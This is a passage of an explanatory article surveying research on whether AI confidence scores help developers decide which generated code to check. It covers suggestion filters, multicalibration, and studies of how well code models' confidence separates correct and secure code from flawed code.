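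Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a more dramatic medical example. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and raises an alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both independently raise an alarm, the chance is 83.1%.

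Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether complementary value predicts how much an AI helps people. In their experiment, 421 participants estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features of each house that participants could make little sense of, because the researchers had disguised their names and scales. This AI had more than twice the complementary value of the other. It reduced participants' errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other AI. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small, so people apparently used little of the extra information. The difference was larger, 6.94 against 5.31, when an explanation also highlighted the features through which the AI added something new.

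The same paper reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that people made poor use of one clue in particular, flickering faces. The AI used this clue well, but people's use of it improved only partly when they saw the AI's predictions. A signal's value is therefore an upper limit on what a user will gain from it, and the gain can be much smaller.

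### Counting the same evidence twice

The gain can even be negative. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of an AI's signal *A* to a human with information *H* as v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H), which is the same idea as complementary value. They then prove, for squared error and similar measures of loss, that

actual benefit of the AI = v(A | H) − cost of using the signal badly

The second term can be larger than the first, for example because of *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they rely on the same evidence.

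The developer with the hunch can make this mistake if her hunch and the narrow score both depend only on whether the code uses a popular library. They always agree, so the score adds nothing, and code they both favour is right 95% of the time. If she counts them as two independent pieces of evidence, she will put the chance that the code is right at 97.6%, which is above the threshold, and stop checking. The average time she spends then rises from 10.6 minutes to 11.7, even though the score is calibrated and her calculation is otherwise correct.

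Amin and colleagues work out when this does more harm than good for a person who estimates a number from many small clues. They define the *overlap* as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, the AI always helps, even though the person counts some evidence twice. If it is above one half, the AI makes the person's estimates worse unless it is accurate enough. In one of their examples, where the overlap is 0.67, the AI must be about two thirds as precise as the person's own information before it helps. They also argue that the overlap stays about the same as AIs improve, as long as the AIs keep drawing on the same kinds of sources.

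This theoretical result relies on convenient assumptions, such as normally distributed errors, and doesn't establish how large the overlap is in programming. The overlap is probably large when the developer and the model judge the same code by the same cues, such as tidy names and familiar patterns. It should be smaller when the score is based on something the developer hasn't seen, such as how 20 other samples behaved when the tool ran them. A separate difficulty is deciding what the developer should do when a score contradicts her own confidence.

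### Acting on the estimate without showing it

Toolmakers can avoid some of these problems by having the tool itself use the estimate. Inline completions are an obvious place to do this, because even rejected suggestions take time to read. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers did a short task with GitHub Copilot and then labeled what they had been doing at each moment of the recording. They spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and accepted about a third of the suggestions they saw.

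The same team then designed a rule for when to show a suggestion. Showing it costs the programmer the time to read it. If she accepts it, she saves the time she would have spent writing the code, minus the time she spends editing the suggestion. So it is worth showing only when

probability of acceptance > reading time / (writing time − editing time)

If a suggestion takes 5 seconds to read and 10 to edit, and would have taken 30 to write, the tool should show it only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The programmer sees only whether a suggestion appears, not this probability.

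The researchers' filter runs whenever the programmer pauses. One model predicts from the context whether a suggestion is worth generating, and another predicts whether the programmer would accept a generated suggestion. The researchers tested the filter on records of 535 programmers and about 168,000 suggestions. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers would have rejected 95% of those. The tool could have avoided generating 13% of the hidden suggestions. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 250, including about 12 that programmers would have accepted. These figures were calculated from past sessions, so they don't show how programmers would have behaved with the filter on.

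Every term in the rule also depends on what the programmer has in mind, which the tool can't observe. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers who were busy writing new code often kept typing without stopping to verify a suggestion. Those who had just written a comment to steer Copilot usually examined what it produced. A suggestion that interrupts the programmer at one moment may therefore be welcome a minute later. The tool has to infer the programmer's state from evidence such as recent typing and earlier rejections, and the quality of that inference limits how accurate its predictions can be.

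The code editor Cursor has a similar threshold built into its completion model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the model with a reward of 0.75 for each accepted suggestion, −0.25 for each rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *q*, a suggestion earns 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 25%. (The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors.) The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Together, these figures suggest that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. Unlike the results of the test on past sessions, these figures come from people using the tool.

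Both systems predict whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, which is different from whether the code is correct. Mozannar and colleagues saw programmers accept suggestions before properly checking them, sometimes just to read them with syntax colouring. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. A filter trained on acceptance counts all accepted suggestions as successes, while the accept-or-check model requires the probability that the code is correct.

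Meta uses a score that predicts harm instead. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can skip human review. Meta needed to save reviewers' time because the number of changes per developer had grown by 51% in a year, mostly due to AI agents. RADAR relies partly on a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious failure in a live product. The paper illustrates the aim with the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause such failures. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause a failure of this kind.

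The threshold depends on where a change comes from. Among changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For automated sources, the safest 20% qualify, or 50% if the source has a good safety record. A language model must also review the code and rate its confidence that the change is safe at least 8 out of 10. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and serious failures were a fiftieth as common.

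Those two comparisons are weak evidence of the effect of skipping human review, because RADAR picks the changes that were already least likely to fail. Stronger evidence comes from experts who examined the failures and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If they are right, *d* was zero for these errors. But the experts already knew how each case had turned out, and they looked only at serious failures, not at the smaller bugs that reviewers also catch. Meta could test this more directly by sending a random sample of qualifying changes to human reviewers and counting the problems they find.

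## Why can a well-calibrated confidence value still be hard to use?

When a developer sees a confidence score next to some code, she usually already has an opinion about the code. She may have read it or used the same library before, so she has to combine her confidence with the model's. A calibrated score is right on average over all the times it appears, but it can still be badly wrong for the code she feels sure about. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even a perfectly calibrated score can therefore mislead anyone who trusts higher scores more.

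### A worked counterexample

Suppose an assistant gives each piece of code a score of 0.4 or 0.6. The developer reads the code before she looks at the score. Her self-confidence, which here means how sure she is that the code is right, is either low or high. All four combinations are equally common, and the code is right this often:

| | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low self-confidence | 10% | 80% | 45% |
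| High self-confidence | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Both levels | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Both scores are calibrated, as the bottom row shows. Her self-confidence is also informative, since the code is right more often when she feels confident. But in those cases, code with the lower score is right 70% of the time and code with the higher score only 40%, so she should trust the lower-scored code more.

Figures like these could arise if she and the model are both more confident in code written in a familiar style, which makes mistakes in that code hard for either to spot. When she is confident despite a low score, she may know something about her company's systems that isn't available to the model.

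Say she has to accept or reject each piece of code, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. She should then accept code that is more than 50% likely to be right. When her self-confidence is low, this means accepting only at 0.6, and 85% of her decisions are correct. When it is high, she has four options:

| Policy when self-confidence is high | Correct decisions at high self-confidence | Correct decisions overall |
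|---|---|---|
| Accept only at 0.4 | 65% | 75% |
| Accept at both scores | 55% | 70% |
| Reject at both scores | 45% | 65% |
| Accept only at 0.6 | 35% | 60% |

The best policy accepts code with the lower score and rejects code with the higher one. Anyone who trusts higher scores at least as much as lower ones has to choose from the other three rows and can't get above 70%. Choosing among those three policies at random doesn't help, because it only averages their results.

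Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a policy *monotone* if a rise in the score or in the person's own confidence never makes her less likely to accept. They construct cases like this one for any number of confidence levels, and their proof also covers a score that equals the true probability given all the model's inputs. A more accurate model with the same inputs may therefore have the same problem, because the developer's confidence depends on information missing from those inputs.

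The stakes determine how likely the code must be to be right before she should accept it without checking. The reversal changes her decision only if that threshold is between 40% and 70%. At the 96.5% threshold from the earlier example, she should check all four kinds of code.

The paper calls people who follow monotone policies rational, which is a little odd, since a developer who knew the percentages in the table would not follow one. But she doesn't know them, and would have to discover the reversal from experience while reading the scores in the opposite way to most people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined data from 471 people who answered questions, saw an AI's confidence and could then revise their answers. The higher the AI's confidence in an answer, the more people moved towards it, whatever their initial confidence.

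### Human-alignment and multicalibration

A score has *human-alignment* if it never produces such reversals. If the model's score and the person's own confidence are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the model must be right at least as often in the first group. The worked example violates this rule twice. When self-confidence is high, the chance that the code is right falls by 30 points as the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. When the score is 0.6, that chance falls by 40 points as self-confidence goes from low to high.

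The positive theorem guarantees that if alignment is perfect, some monotone policy is optimal. If there are violations of up to α, some monotone policy comes close, and its expected payoff falls short of the best by at most

α × [(accept right − reject right) + 1.5 × (reject wrong − accept wrong)]

where each term is the payoff of that decision. If a correct decision earns 1 and a mistake earns 0, the limit is 2.5α, so violations of up to 4 percentage points can lower accuracy by at most 10. With the 40-point violation in the example, the guarantee is empty, although the actual loss is only 5 points.

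A useful score needs separation as well as alignment, because alignment makes the best policy simple but not necessarily accurate. A score of 0.5 for all code would be perfectly aligned with the developer's self-confidence, but she could do no better than follow her own judgement, which would make 55% of her decisions correct. With the misaligned score, she could get 70% right even with a monotone policy.

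One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list as well as on average. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Their example is a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low score. The score may match the community's average repayment rate, but it harms the members who would repay. They also showed that multicalibrating a predictor need not make it less accurate.

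Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez apply this to groups defined by the person's self-confidence, and prove that multicalibration across these groups is enough for alignment. One of their methods has three steps:

1. Sort past cases by how confident the person was before she saw the score.
2. Within each level of confidence, sort the cases by score and divide them into bins of equal size.
3. Replace each score with the share of cases in its bin that turned out to be right.

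In the worked example, the tool would show 0.1 or 0.8 when the developer's self-confidence is low, and 0.7 or 0.4 when it is high. She could then accept everything above 0.5 and decide correctly 75% of the time. But the tool would need a measure of her self-confidence before it could set a score, and it would need enough past cases at every level. Two developers might also see different scores for the same code.

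### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) used only data that others had collected. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone in one of four tasks, recognising cities from photos, which also had the best alignment. This fits the theory, but the tasks could differ in many other ways.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, then ran an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and stated how confident she was that it was red. She then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change her guess. Each correct final guess won a point, worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

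The AI's confidence was calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, if a pile had more red cards than the AI's confidence implied, the game tended to show black ones, and vice versa. Across rounds with the same AI confidence, participants therefore tended to feel surer of red when red was less likely. The largest alignment violation was 20 percentage points in this group, compared with 6 in a group that saw an unbiased selection and 10 in a group whose cards exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's confidence. A fourth group had its cards chosen the same way as the least aligned group but used a multicalibrated AI, which reduced the largest violation to 12 points. The researchers used data from 302 of the 703 participants to multicalibrate the AI and divided the rest among the four groups.

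The researchers measured how often people's final guess was the pile's majority colour. When the first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups ended with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than the least aligned group. When the first guess was right, they did so 1 or 2 points less often.

The 15-point difference probably overstates what a toolmaker could gain from better alignment. In the least aligned group, the game chose cards that tended to agree with the AI, so when the cards misled people, the AI was less likely to contradict them. The comparison with the multicalibrated AI is fairer because the selection of cards was the same. In that comparison, multicalibration improved final guesses by only 2 points, whether the first guess was right or wrong, and the evidence for an improvement was weak when the first guess was wrong. The best possible monotone policy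 was almost equally good in all the groups, so the limit in the theorem can't explain much of the difference between them. Alignment may instead have made a good policy easier to find.

### Learning when to trust a score

In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied how hard it is to find that policy through experience. They measured *regret*, the total payoff a learner loses over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Suppose there are *H* levels of self-confidence and *B* possible scores. Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the right decision for every combination, and in the worst case her regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T).

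With perfect alignment, her best policy is to set one threshold for each level of self-confidence and accept everything above it. With 4 levels and 100 scores, she has to learn 4 thresholds instead of 400 separate decisions. The researchers designed an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than √(H × T × log T), regardless of the number of possible scores.

They tested it on data from the four groups in the card game and the four earlier tasks. In every case except predicting people's incomes, it had lower regret than an algorithm that learned each combination separately, even though alignment was never perfect. In the income task, higher AI confidence often didn't mean a higher chance of a positive outcome, even among people with the same self-confidence.

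These results are about algorithms, and people may learn differently. They also assume the learner always finds out what would have happened with the other choice. A developer who rejects a suggestion rarely learns whether it would have worked, so she may never discover that she has been rejecting good code. Finally, the results assume the model stays the same, but an update to a coding assistant could change what its scores mean.

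### Deliberately wrong scores

Another approach is to give up calibration. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, collected thousands of judgments about paintings, city photos, sarcasm and incomes, which people could revise after seeing advice. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants. The researchers trained a model to predict how people would respond to the advice, then used it to choose the displayed confidence expected to lead to the best final answers. This made the advice look more certain than it was, without changing which answer it recommended.

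They then tested the altered advice on new participants, 50 per task. In the US, it improved accuracy and confidence in nearly all tasks. In the UK, where they repeated two of the tasks, final accuracy was higher than with the original advice, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement in accuracy across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

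Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez offer their theory partly to explain this puzzling result. But Vodrahalli and colleagues' method keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't remove reversals. A simpler explanation is that people followed the advice too rarely. On their own, they were right about 64% of the time on paintings and 71% on cities, while the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time. Exaggerated confidence made them rely more on advice that was more accurate than their own answers, and it helped most in the tasks where the advice was most accurate.

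Exaggerated confidence can also do harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time in every condition. The AI's advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was calibrated, but by only 7.2 points when its confidence averaged 80%, because people accepted more wrong advice. When its confidence averaged 60%, the gain was 6.5 points.

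Altered confidence scores can mislead users, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge. They say their method is not ready for practical use and that they aimed to show why designers should model how people respond to advice. One reason to alter scores is that people often misread probabilities, so an accurate number can still leave them with a wrong belief. But a score adjusted for one decision may be harmful in another. A developer who sees 99% instead of 95% may skip a check that was worth doing. She may also learn to discount the scores, an effect that Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, people received feedback and were told when the AI's confidence was too high or too low. Most then recognised the miscalibration, but they also trusted the AI's answers less, and their results didn't improve.

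The best distortion also depends on its purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. Practising with an AI that understated its confidence improved their own calibration when they later worked without it, while practising with a calibrated version of the same AI did not. Vodrahalli and colleagues, by contrast, found that overstated confidence was helpful. The paper argues that its result doesn't justify secretly misreporting confidence, and that the calibrated value should remain available. Multicalibration avoids this objection because every number it produces is still an honest estimate.

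### Where the theory stops short of programming

The theorems assume that an outcome is either right or wrong and that the person has two choices. Code can pass its tests and still be insecure, and *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work checked confidence against general tasks or whether code functions correctly, not whether it is secure. A score could be aligned with a developer's judgement of one property but not the other. It also isn't clear what a monotone policy would be when she can edit or test the code. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think their analysis could extend to more than two outcomes and decisions, but expect sequences of decisions, such as supervising a coding agent, to be much harder.

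The theory also assumes that the person forms her own judgement before she sees the AI's confidence. But a developer rarely has her own version of the code to compare, so she forms her judgement while reading the AI's code. If the score is already on the screen, it can influence how confident she becomes, and the tool can no longer measure what she would have thought without it.

A tool could hide its confidence score until the developer has rated the code herself. That might be practical for a pull request that takes half an hour to review, but hardly for an inline completion that she accepts or rejects in a second. Even where it is practical, the same rating might come to mean something different over time, because a person's self-confidence can drift towards the confidence of an AI she works with. The tool would then have to collect new ratings and multicalibrate its scores again.

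## How well does a code model's confidence separate right code from wrong code?

Researchers test whether wrong code tends to score lower than right code by having models write hundreds or thousands of programs, running the programs, and comparing the results with the models' confidence. They have mostly found a weak relationship between confidence and correctness. Rescaling, the usual remedy for misleading scores, improves their calibration but doesn't make right and wrong code easier to tell apart.

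### Calibration error, Brier score and skill

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) puts outputs with similar scores into groups and measures how far each group's average confidence is from the share of its outputs that are right:

ECE = Σ (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for right code and 0 for wrong code. Lower values are better for both measures.

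A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how often the model is right. If a share *p* of the outputs is right, assigning every output a confidence of *p* gives a Brier score of p × (1 − p). Researchers therefore often report a *skill score*, which is 1 − Brier ÷ [p × (1 − p)]. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions that do only as well as that constant confidence, and negative for worse ones.

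The ten outputs from the first section, eight right and two wrong, show how the measures differ. With the graded score, the five outputs at 100% are all right, so they add nothing to the Brier score. Each of the three right outputs at 60% adds 0.4² = 0.16, and each of the two wrong ones adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 1.2, so the average is 0.12.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | Area under the ROC curve |
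|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (always 80%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Graded (100% or 60%) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Low-reading (40% or 30%) | 0.54 | 0.31 | −0.91 | 1.0 |
| Low-reading, relabelled (100% or 0%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The flat score has a perfect ECE and the low-reading score has the worst, even though the low-reading score ranks the outputs far better. Only the area under the ROC curve measures separation alone, while the Brier and skill scores combine it with calibration.

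### What rescaling can fix

*Platt scaling* is a common way to relabel scores. It replaces a score *s* with

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w × s + b))

and chooses *w* and *b* to fit past results as closely as possible. When *w* is positive, this curve always rises. An output that scored higher than another before rescaling still does so afterwards, so the area under the ROC curve stays the same. (If high scores go with wrong code, *w* comes out negative and the order reverses.)

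When a score contains almost no information, the best fit has *w* close to zero, so every output gets roughly the model's average success rate as its score. That makes the ECE fall to almost zero. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, call this "bucket collapse".

One study tested three models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, on writing short Python functions, completing single lines in real projects, and fixing one-line bugs. Where tests were available, the study counted code as right if it passed them all. It also used a stricter definition, an exact match with the code a person had written. GPT-3.5's line completions passed the tests 33% of the time and matched the original 24% of the time. About half of the completions that passed differed from the original, and 7% of the exact matches failed a test, mostly because the tests were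 unreliable.

The researchers compared four kinds of confidence:

- the average probability of the tokens
- the product of those probabilities
- a number the model stated when asked about its code
- the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its code was correct

None of the confidence measures worked consistently without rescaling, and the best skill score was about 0.05. Among line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests.

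Platt scaling cut the average expected calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03, but in most combinations of model, task and measure, the skill score after rescaling was still below 0.05. The best was 0.15, which has some value, since Spiess and colleagues note that Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. The rescaling also didn't transfer well. When the team fitted the curve to line completions and used it on whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

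Giving the model similar examples worked better than rescaling alone. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 five earlier line completions, told it which had been right, and asked it to judge a new one. Random examples didn't help, but examples similar to the new case raised the skill score to 0.08, or 0.15 after rescaling. Rescaling without examples gave a score of zero.

Calibration can also improve simply because a model gets better at coding. GPT-3.5's average token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.69 on bug fixes, where the model was right 20% of the time, but only 0.14 on short functions, where it was right 72% of the time. In both cases it predicted success worse than a constant prediction would have. A model that is always about 90% confident becomes well calibrated once it is right about 90% of the time, so a low calibration error in a newer model is weak evidence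 that developers can use its confidence scores to decide which code to check.

### High confidence in failing programs

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) is the most detailed study of how well confidence separates right code from wrong code. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenCoder-8B on three sets of Python problems with tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short functions, and BigCodeBench contains harder tasks that use many software libraries.

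The average token probability was usually above 0.90 for both passing and failing programs. On HumanEval+, passing programs scored only 0.007 to 0.012 higher than failing ones. On BigCodeBench, two models were more confident in their failing programs. CodeLlama averaged 0.956 on failing programs compared with 0.943 on passing ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 0.920 compared with 0.897. The other two models showed no significant difference on that benchmark.

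Averages can hide useful differences, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried 17 measures taken during or after generation, including disagreement between repeated samples and ratings from a second model. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the measure that best separated failing programs from passing ones for each model and problem set had an area under the ROC curve between 0.598 and 0.696. No measure was best throughout. In the accept-or-check example, the narrow score had an area of 0.64 and saved the developer no time.

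They then kept only the programs each model was most confident about, as a developer might when deciding which code to accept without reading it. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's success rate rose from 46% for all programs to 66% for the most confident tenth, while OpenCoder's stayed at 71%. On BigCodeBench, the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's and Qwen2.5-Coder's programs contained no passing programs, although a random tenth would have contained about seven or nine, so checking the lowest-confidence programs first would have been worse than checking at random.

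Extra training to follow instructions didn't reliably help the models' confidence separate right code from wrong code. It raised OpenCoder's average confidence in failing MBPP+ programs from 0.87 to 0.92, while separation stayed close to chance. DeepSeek-Coder's separation improved from 0.44 to 0.57. Letting the models say "I don't know" didn't reliably prevent confident errors either. In one example, the prompt told OpenCoder to answer only if it was more than 95% confident and otherwise to say "I don't know". Asked to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, OpenCoder confidently wrote code for a sum of two squares.

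These are small open models, much weaker than those developers now use for demanding work. Their success rates on BigCodeBench ranged from 6.5% to 23.8%. The researchers chose them partly because they needed access to token probabilities and internal states, and didn't establish whether larger commercial models behave the same way. The figures probably don't apply to larger models, but one cause of the problem doesn't depend on a model's size.

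### Likely text and working code

Token probabilities measure how likely the text is, so they can be low for a harmless choice, such as a variable name, and high for a mistake. For example, an assistant might write code that waits 30 seconds for a server to reply when the company's servers can take 60. Many public programs use 30, so the model may give that number a probability of 0.98 even though it is wrong for these servers.

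A model's confidence may not separate wrong code from right code when no single token looks wrong. In one example from Rathnasuriya and Yang, a program compared only neighbouring items in a list when it should have compared every pair. Each line was plausible, and the model's average confidence in the program was about the same as in a correct solution.

Averaging token probabilities can also hide an unlikely token. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.20, the average is still 0.98. This matters most when a model revises existing code, because it copies most of the text and makes only a few real choices. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, therefore tried using the lowest token probability in the revision. They tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on fixing bugs, fixing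 security flaws and responding to code-review comments.

For bug fixes, the lowest probability was better than the averages at ranking right fixes above wrong ones. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.26 to 0.45 for the lowest probability and 0.13 to 0.39 for the averages. If a model gets a third of its fixes right, these ranges correspond to areas under the ROC curve of roughly 0.70 to 0.84 and 0.60 to 0.79.

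But a fix counted as right here only if it exactly matched the developer's own, which token probabilities are well suited to predicting. When Lin and colleagues counted a security fix as right if it passed an automated code scan, the correlation for the lowest probability was only 0.00 to 0.18. Some of the difference may come from the task, but Spiess and colleagues also found that raw probabilities were better calibrated for exact matches than for passing tests. Developers usually care whether code works, so validating a score on exact matches may overstate its usefulness.

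The lowest probability also did worse than the averages at ranking responses to review comments. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because a comment such as "we need a unified system for this" allows many good edits, so a low probability is a weaker sign of a mistake.

They also replaced the single Platt curve with a separate one for each cluster of similar revisions. This can change the ranking, because two revisions with the same original score may fall in different clusters. Like multicalibration, this method helps because it uses extra information about each case. For review comments, it reduced the ECE of the lowest probability in 11 of 14 models, for example from 0.21 to 0.10 in CodeLlama-70B. The paper reports results for the best of many clustering settings, so gains in practice may be smaller.

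### Confidence in single lines

A developer reviewing a long function would rather know which line to distrust than how likely the whole function is to be right. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) studied line-level confidence for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. When a program failed its tests, they had two stronger models look for the smallest change that would make it pass, and counted the changed lines as wrong. In one program by GPT-4o, the only change needed was replacing "≥" with ">".

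They compared the raw token probabilities with three alternatives. One was to generate more solutions and see which lines stayed the same. Another was to ask the model to rate each line. The third was a *probe*, a small estimator trained to predict wrong lines from the internal state of a language model that reads the code. The results for GPT-4o's lines were:

| Source of confidence | Area under the ROC curve | Skill score after rescaling |
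|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Agreement with other samples | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The probes use the internal state of a much smaller model than GPT-4o, so a toolmaker could use them even with a commercial model whose internal state is inaccessible. But these results combine four problem sets of very different difficulty. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in HumanEval+ and only 24% of those taken from popular GitHub projects. A score can therefore separate right code from wrong partly by reflecting which set a line comes from, which a developer would often know anyway.

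When Gros and Devanbu tested the probes on a problem set they had left out of the training data, the area under the ROC curve for GPT-4o's lines fell to between 0.55 and 0.67. On the GitHub problems, the most realistic of the four sets, the best skill score was 0.08. A probe may work well in a company that can train it on its own code and test results, but these figures give little reason to expect a ready-made probe to do so. Even accurate confidence scores for each line would not show whether highlighting doubtful code helps programmers.

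### Stated confidence in secure code

Stated confidence ranked lines fairly well, but the numbers can be far too high. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 tasks that invite security mistakes. Each model then stated the probability that its code was secure. Code counted as secure only if it passed the ordinary tests and withstood an attack.

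| Model | Secure programs | ECE of stated confidence | Rated at least 80% but not secure (share of all programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 34% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 38% |

Of the programs GPT-4o-mini wrote, 34% got a high rating but were not secure, and only about 14% were secure. Even if all the secure programs also got a high rating, about 70% of the highly rated programs would be insecure.

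The comparison somewhat overstates the models' overconfidence, because the prompt told them to assume that the code worked, but the researchers counted broken code as insecure. When the researchers excluded programs that failed the ordinary tests, the ECE fell by 31% to 39%, to between 0.15 and 0.29, which means the models were still overconfident. The study doesn't report how well the ratings ranked secure code above insecure code, so it can't show whether rescaled ratings would be useful.

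Ratings were less accurate for code in real projects. The models received a description of a known vulnerability and the relevant files, then wrote a change to fix it. Between 70% and 83% of the changes were insecure despite a rating of at least 80%. These figures are high partly because changes that failed to build also counted as insecure. Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini were already old when the researchers ran these experiments in February 2026, and newer models may rate their work more accurately.

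Unlike the models in this experiment, a coding agent can build the project and run the tests before it states its confidence. The improvement after excluding broken programs suggests that such checks could make the agent's stated confidence more accurate, but they could also make it misleadingly high if the tests miss a mistake. None of the studies described here measured how often an agent is right when it says it has finished a task.

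### Regenerating low-confidence code

If a confidence score separated right code from wrong code, a tool could use it to replace bad code before the developer sees it. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tried this with three small models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. A probe estimated how uncertain the model was about each program, and if the estimate was above a threshold, the model tried again, up to five times. In a second version, the model tried again until its code passed the tests.

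| Problems and model | First attempt | Retry when uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 18% | 24% | 38% |

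Retrying when uncertain lowered the success rate in five of six cases. If the confidence score separates right from wrong code poorly, some correct programs get retried, and the new version may be wrong. But the evidence of harm is weak, so the safer conclusion is that retrying didn't reliably help. The HumanEval results come from only 31 problems, and two of the three declines there were one problem each. On BigCodeBench, with 155 problems, the two declines were five and six problems, and the one improvement was nine.

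Retrying until the tests passed helped every time, but this was almost inevitable because the same tests decided whether the final code was right. The strongest confidence measure in the paper has the same advantage. It is the share of several attempts that passed the tests, and it had a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness for two of the three models. Rakasi and colleagues call it "P(True)", a name other researchers use for a model's judgement of its own answer. The security study likewise reports an ECE of almost zero for a score based on the share of 20 attempts that passed its tests. A tool that can calculate these scores already has the tests, so it could run them on the code it is about to show.

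Even when confidence identifies the right programs to repair, the model may not be able to repair them. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* used rescaled confidence to select programs that were probably insecure and asked the models to fix them. At most 2.4% of the selected programs became secure. With two of the three models, the attempts also broke about 70% of the programs that had worked before. The models never succeeded when a fix required replacing an unsafe function with a safe one. They usually kept the unsafe function and added superficial checks around it.

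## Do people change their decisions when they see a confidence value?

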